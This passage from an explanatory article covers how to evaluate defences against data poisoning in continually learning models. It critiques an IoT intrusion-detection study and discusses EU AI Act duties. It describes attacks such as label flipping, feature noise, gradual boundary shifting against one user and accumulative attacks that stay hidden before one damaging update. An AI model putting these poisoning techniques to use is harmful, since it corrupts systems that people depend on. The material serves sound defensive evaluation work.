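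A large comparison can make a weak defence look safe. If none of four stored attacks was designed with the defence in mind, running them 1,800 times precisely measures only how the defence performs against attackers who do not know about it. A few weeks spent trying to break that one defence may be more informative. The stored attacks are still useful for ruling out defences that fail against simple poisoning, and for checking that a later change to the software has not reopened an old weakness.

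### What EU law requires

Some operators will soon have a legal reason to test for poisoning. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient when unauthorised third parties try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that manipulate the training data, which the Act calls data poisoning. The Act uses "model poisoning" more narrowly than NIST does, for attacks on ready-made components that developers use in training.

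Under the same article, developers of systems that keep learning after release must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must deal with any such feedback loops. This applies to a system that labels new data with its own predictions, even if no one is attacking it.

A step counter would not normally count as high-risk. But the Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so it could cover a model that learned from pressure sensors to protect a water network. A second high-risk group is AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws.

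These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 15 asks the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness, but it does not set a share of poisoned data that a system must withstand or name a tool for testing this. Until those benchmarks and measurement methods exist, a provider will have to justify its own choice of attacks, and a high score against a library's standard attacks would be weak evidence that a system is robust if its environment keeps changing.

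## Measuring a defence when the data keep changing

A fair test of a defence needs four streams of data: one with no change or attack, one with a real change, one with an attack, and one with both. The simplest test, which poisons a stable stream and measures how much accuracy the model keeps, does not show whether the model can adapt to real changes. A walking app that stopped learning after its release would pass that test easily, but it would work poorly for users who later moved their phones to handbags.

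The invented figures below give the app's percentage accuracy on each stream under three policies.

| Stream | Learn from everything | Learn from nothing | Learn from filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change, no attack | 95 | 95 | 94 |
| Real change only | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| Attack only | 70 | 95 | 90 |
| Both | 55 | 60 | 72 |

In normal use, the filter lowers the score by one point because it throws away some honest data. It lowers the score by 15 points during a real change and prevents a 20-point loss during an attack. A test with only an attack would miss the 15-point drop, and the app that learns from nothing would rank first.

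Only the stream with both an attack and a change shows whether the attack does more harm during a change. Without a filter, the attack causes a 25-point drop in a stable environment (95 − 70) and a 35-point drop during a change (90 − 55), so a patient attacker would wait for a change.

The best policy depends on how common attacks are. Suppose the data are changing in 20% of weeks and an attack independently occurs in 5%. Average accuracy is then 92.7% for learning from everything, 90.0% for filtering and 88.0% for learning from nothing. If attacks occur in half of all weeks, accuracy falls to 80.5% for learning from everything and 88.3% for filtering, and stays at 88.0% for learning from nothing. These averages weight all mistakes equally, which is reasonable for a step counter but not for a medical alarm.

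### Scoring each prediction before the model learns from it

Prequential evaluation tests a model on each new data point before the model trains on it. The walking app makes a prediction, the tester records whether it was right, and the app then learns from the label. Every data point therefore tests the current model, and the tester does not need a separate test set that could go out of date.

An average over the whole stream can hide a serious failure. If the app is 95% accurate for 9,000 examples and 50% accurate for the next 1,000, its overall accuracy is still 90.5%. Rolling accuracy, the share of correct predictions among the last k examples, shows the fall much more clearly. With k = 200, it drops to about 50% within 200 examples of the change. Rolling accuracy also shows how long the app takes to recover and how long the damage lasts after the attacker stops. A smaller k reveals changes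 sooner but makes the estimate noisier. At a true accuracy of 95%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points for k = 200 and 3.1 for k = 50.

An example in a poisoned stream can have a true label and a different label that the app receives. The app has to train on the received label, but the tester should score the app's predictions against the true one. If an attacker flips every label and the app learns the false labels well, it might score 95% against the received labels and only 5% against the true ones. An operator in the field has only the received labels, so the tester should calculate both scores and use the gap between them to measure how badly the attack would mislead the operator.

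A defence also has to be scored at the times when an attack could do harm. A test that scores only the last model would miss an attack that ruined the app for months before the app recovered.

### Baselines that need no real learning

An accuracy figure means little until the tester compares it with trivial baselines. One baseline always predicts the most common category. Another repeats the last correct label, which works well when the data arrive in order. If an app classifies two-second windows and people change activity every five minutes, the last label is wrong once in 150 windows. This baseline would be 99.3% accurate, so a trained classifier with 97% accuracy would do worse than simply repeating the last label. A third baseline is a frozen copy of the original model, which shows whether learning in the field helped.

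Balanced accuracy is the share of each category's examples that the model classifies correctly, averaged across the categories. With two categories, the first baseline always scores 50%, because it gives every example the same answer and so gets all of one category right and all of the other wrong.

### Five online learners on IoT traffic

A recent study shows how much these baselines matter. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang poisoned a stream of IoT network traffic from the IoTID20 dataset and tested five learners that update with each new example. The Hoeffding Tree and the Hoeffding Adaptive Tree are single decision trees, and the second also adapts to drift. Leveraging Bagging, Adaptive Random Forest and Streaming Random Patches each combine many trees.

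One attack flipped labels, and the other kept the labels but added random noise to every feature, up to 10% of that feature's range in either direction. The researchers poisoned between 0% and 100% of the training data in steps of 20 percentage points, and published tables for 0%, 40% and 100%.

Their defence was adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked data so that it learns to cope with such data. They applied the same kind of attack to each incoming batch, whether or not it was already poisoned, and trained on both versions. At the 100% level, they highlight F1 scores of 0.904 for Streaming Random Patches under label flipping and 0.933 for Leveraging Bagging under noise.

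Both need comparing with constant guessing. The paper does not state how many examples belong to each class, but the scores make it possible to work this out. Recall equals accuracy in every row of the results, which happens when researchers average each class's score in proportion to its size. Under that method, a model that always predicts a class with share s of the data gets

accuracy = s, precision = s², F1 = 2s²/(1 + s).

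| | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, s = 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.887 | 0.914 |
| Published, 14 results | 0.942 | 0.888 | 0.914 |
| Formula, s = 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Published, 9 results | 0.058 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

The small difference in precision comes from rounding, since 0.9423² is 0.888. The two shares add up to 1, as they should if there are two classes. So 23 of the 60 published results look like those of a model that always gives the same answer. Such a model is useless for detecting attacks on a network, because it raises an alarm for all traffic or for none.

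The drift alarms support this reading. The researchers ran EDDM, a drift detector related to DDM that tracks the gaps between errors, on each model's predictions. All 14 models with an accuracy of 0.942 and an F1 of 0.914 set off 13 alarms each, and all nine with an accuracy of 0.058 and an F1 of 0.006 set off ten each. Different learners under different attacks would be unlikely to produce the same counts unless their predictions were the same.

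With no attack and no defence, none of the five learners beat always guessing the same class on accuracy or F1. Leveraging Bagging scored slightly lower on both, at 0.898 and 0.911, but its precision of 0.928 implies that it recognised about half of the smaller class. It was arguably the most useful of the five, although it ranked last on accuracy.

Always guessing the most common label also explains why some models seemed so robust. The Hoeffding Tree scored 0.942 both with clean labels and with 40% of labels flipped. After those flips, the larger class still has 0.6 × 0.942 + 0.4 × 0.058 = 59% of the labels, so such a model gives the same answer. Its answer changes only when more than half the labels are flipped. Relative Loss of Robustness, the measure Korycki and Krawczyk introduced, would be zero at 40% because it compares a model only with its own performance on clean data.

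### A defence that poisons clean data

The next table gives accuracy under label flipping, first without the defence and then with it.

| Learner | No labels flipped | 40% flipped | 100% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding Tree | 0.942 → 0.058 | 0.942 → 0.058 | 0.058 → 0.058 |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 0.942 → 0.942 | 0.942 → 0.058 | 0.058 → 0.703 |
| Leveraging Bagging | 0.898 → 0.429 | 0.191 → 0.296 | 0.058 → 0.543 |
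| Adaptive Random Forest | 0.942 → 0.123 | 0.839 → 0.076 | 0.058 → 0.058 |
| Streaming Random Patches | 0.936 → 0.112 | 0.286 → 0.153 | 0.055 → 0.906 |

On clean data, the defence reduced accuracy for four of the five learners, to about 12% or less for three of them. With 40% of labels flipped, it again made four learners worse. When every label was false, it helped three.

The likely reason is that flipping a label twice restores it when there are only two classes. The defence's extra copies are therefore correct if every incoming label is false, but if every incoming label is correct, the copies are false and the defence itself poisons the data. In both cases the model may receive every example once with each label. An online learner can still end up with different models in the two cases, because the copies come after the originals and later examples may have more influence.

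An operator would have to know that all the labels were false before choosing this defence. An operator who knew that could instead reverse the undefended model's answers, which would raise Streaming Random Patches from 0.055 to 0.945, higher than the defended model's 0.906.

Even the highlighted F1 score of 0.904 is lower than the 0.914 from constant guessing. If the larger class makes up 0.942 of the data, the published accuracy and precision imply that the defended model recognised about 95% of that class and 15% of the smaller one. These rates reproduce the published F1 score. They give a balanced accuracy of about 55%, hardly better than constant guessing. These results do not support a claim that the defence is robust to label flipping. Nwokoye and colleagues accept that it did not consistently reduce the damage and that a better version is needed, although they conclude that their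 findings "affirm the effectiveness" of adversarial training.

The results for noise are more encouraging. With 40% of examples altered, the defence raised Leveraging Bagging's accuracy from 0.607 to 0.904, and the defended model recognised more than 80% of the smaller class. But with all examples altered, the highlighted F1 with the defence was 0.933, slightly below the same learner's 0.937 without it.

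An undefended Adaptive Random Forest trained with 40% noisy examples had the best accuracy in the tables, 0.981. On clean data, the same learner only matched the accuracy of always guessing the same class. This difference could easily be chance, because the researchers tested one dataset and published results from single runs, although noise can sometimes help a learner. The clean-data accuracy of undefended Streaming Random Patches also differed between the two experiments, at 0.936 and 0.942. The researchers plan repeated runs, significance tests and further datasets.

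### What the drift alarms measured

An alarm is useful if it comes soon after something changes and rarely at other times. In this study, undefended models often set off as many alarms on clean data as on poisoned data. The Hoeffding Tree set off 13 alarms with clean labels, 13 with 40% of labels flipped and 10 with all of them flipped. A model that always predicts the same class makes an error whenever the other class appears, so its alarms reflect only the order in which the two classes arrive.

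The researchers also counted how many alarms coincided with a poisoned example, and found none under label flipping and at most one per model under noise. They probably ran the detector on a different part of the data from the part they had poisoned. The counts can't be explained by the detector overlooking poison. When every training example is poisoned, every alarm raised on the training stream must coincide with one, yet the count was still zero. With 40% noise, one undefended model had 24 alarms. About ten of them should have coincided with poisoned examples by chance, but only one did.

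The attack also seems to have run at a constant rate from the beginning of the training data, which gives a detector no change to find. A better test would start with clean data, begin the attack at a recorded time, and measure the delay until the first alarm. It would also measure this delay on the stream with a real change but no attack. A plain drift detector should raise an alarm on that stream, but a detector meant to recognise attacks should stay silent.

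### When only one person's results matter

A targeted attack can succeed without noticeably lowering any of the usual scores. If the target is one recording in a test set of 1,000, the attack lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. The standard error of a 95% accuracy measured on 1,000 recordings is about 0.7 points, so the loss is too small to distinguish from sampling error. Precision, recall and F1 hardly change either, because they also summarise many predictions.

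Burkard and Lagesse proposed a metric to address this problem in 2017. They compared it with the existing metrics for a support vector machine that learned from a stream, and argued that no published metric allowed a system to detect poisoning as it happened. Detecting an attack in time to stop it is more demanding than scoring a finished experiment.

The toy walking app shows why accuracy gives little warning. One user walks with a swing of 3.3, just above the boundary at 3. An attacker adds brisk walks labelled "standing", five at a time.

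| False examples | Boundary | Distance of the user's swing above it | Classified correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 5 | 3.10 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 10 | 3.18 | 0.12 | Yes |
| 15 | 3.26 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 20 | 3.33 | −0.03 | No |

Even a test on this user alone shows 100% accuracy until the attack has succeeded, but the distance to the boundary shrinks from the first batch. A support vector machine has a similar distance for each input, which a tester could track for a sample of important users. However, legitimate drift also moves the boundary. Any metric meant to detect attacks, including this one, therefore needs to be tested on a changing data stream to measure how often it raises false alarms.

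### Giving the attacker the same chance to prepare

A defence's measured performance also depends on how hard the attacker tries. A fair test gives the attacker the defence's code, a practice data stream, and fixed limits on poisoned examples and computing time. The attacker tunes the attack on the practice stream, and the tester measures it on a different one, because an attack tuned and measured on the same stream may exploit quirks of that stream. Each defence should face the strongest attack found against it, with the same limits for every defence.

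The tester should try many shares of poisoned data, because damage doesn't always grow steadily. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) proves that, in the setting its theory covers, accuracy drops abruptly once the attack's strength passes a critical value. Experiments on more complex models with real data supported the theory. Kloft and Laskov's web traffic experiment also had a threshold, between 14% and 16% of the traffic for one attack. Testing only 10% and 20% would have shown that the defence failed somewhere in between, and stopping at 10% would have missed the failure.

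The steps in *Online AutoML* were too coarse to find a threshold below 20%, where most attackers would have to operate. A researcher could test 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10%, then add more values between the last success and the first failure. The plan should also include batch size, because the 2023 study found that greedy attacks, which do as much damage as possible at each step, can be extremely efficient when data arrive in small batches, which is how many devices learn.

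An attack may also have no visible effect for a long time. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) describes an attack that first prepares the model without lowering its accuracy, then triggers the damage with one batch. In a simulation on CIFAR-10, a single update after this preparation reduced accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%. Even a clean batch can have a magnified effect on a model prepared this way.

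This attack is especially dangerous for small devices, because some systems monitor only accuracy or recall to save computation. If a test stopped during the quiet phase, the defence would appear to have prevented all damage. The test should therefore run until the attack is complete, and the stream should continue afterwards so that the tester can measure recovery.

### How rankings change

A defence that performs best in one test may do badly in another, even when the attacker has the same goal. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses* (2019) found that the success of defences for online learning depended on how easy the learning problem was. In its theoretical examples, defences worked well on data with few features and well-separated classes, while attackers succeeded more easily on data with many features.

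A filter that protects the one-feature walking app could fail on a camera or microphone, partly because an attacker can move an example further when it has more features. If the filter lets an attacker change each feature by 0.1, an example with one feature can move a Euclidean distance of 0.1, while an example with 768 features can move 0.1 × √768, or about 2.8.

Changing the share of poisoned data can reverse how methods rank. In the IoT experiment, undefended Leveraging Bagging had the lowest F1 of the five learners with 40% noise (0.709) and tied for the highest with 100% noise (0.937). Among the defended models, Streaming Random Patches ranked first when every label was false and fourth when every label was correct. Some of this may be chance, since the results come from single runs. In Hu and Duan's continual-learning tests, described earlier, iCaRL and EWC switched places in a similar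 way.

A table with one average score per defence would hide these reversals. A more informative table shows each defence's result at every share of poison, alongside the result for the same learner without a defence. Repeated runs also show how much the benefit varies, which the operator needs to know if a defence helps by two points on average but the difference ranges from −10 to +14.

### Memory, energy and delay

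A defence also has to run on the device. Adversarial training in the IoT study uses up to twice as many examples, which could roughly double the training work. The researchers call their strategy "cost-utility" in the title but report no figures for memory, energy or delay.

A defence's delay can change the model's accuracy. Suppose a phone produces a two-second window of movement data every two seconds, and the defence needs 2.5 seconds to check each one. After an hour, 1,800 windows have arrived and the phone has checked only 1,440. Checking the remaining 360 would take another 15 minutes, and more windows arrive in the meantime. An ordinary simulation waits for the defence to finish before moving to the next example, so it gives the app a more recent model than a real phone would have. In a realistic prequential test, the phone has to make each prediction with whatever model it has ready.

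Quarantining 80 windows, each with 100 readings on three axes at four bytes per number, takes 96,000 bytes of memory. That is trivial for a phone but a large share of the memory in many microcontrollers.

A defence's energy use is best measured on the real device over a whole day, including the hours without an attack. Noori and Shepherd estimated that their sensor protection would raise power use from 118 to 368 milliwatts. At that rate, a watch with a 1.2 watt-hour battery would last about three hours instead of ten, even if nobody attacked it.
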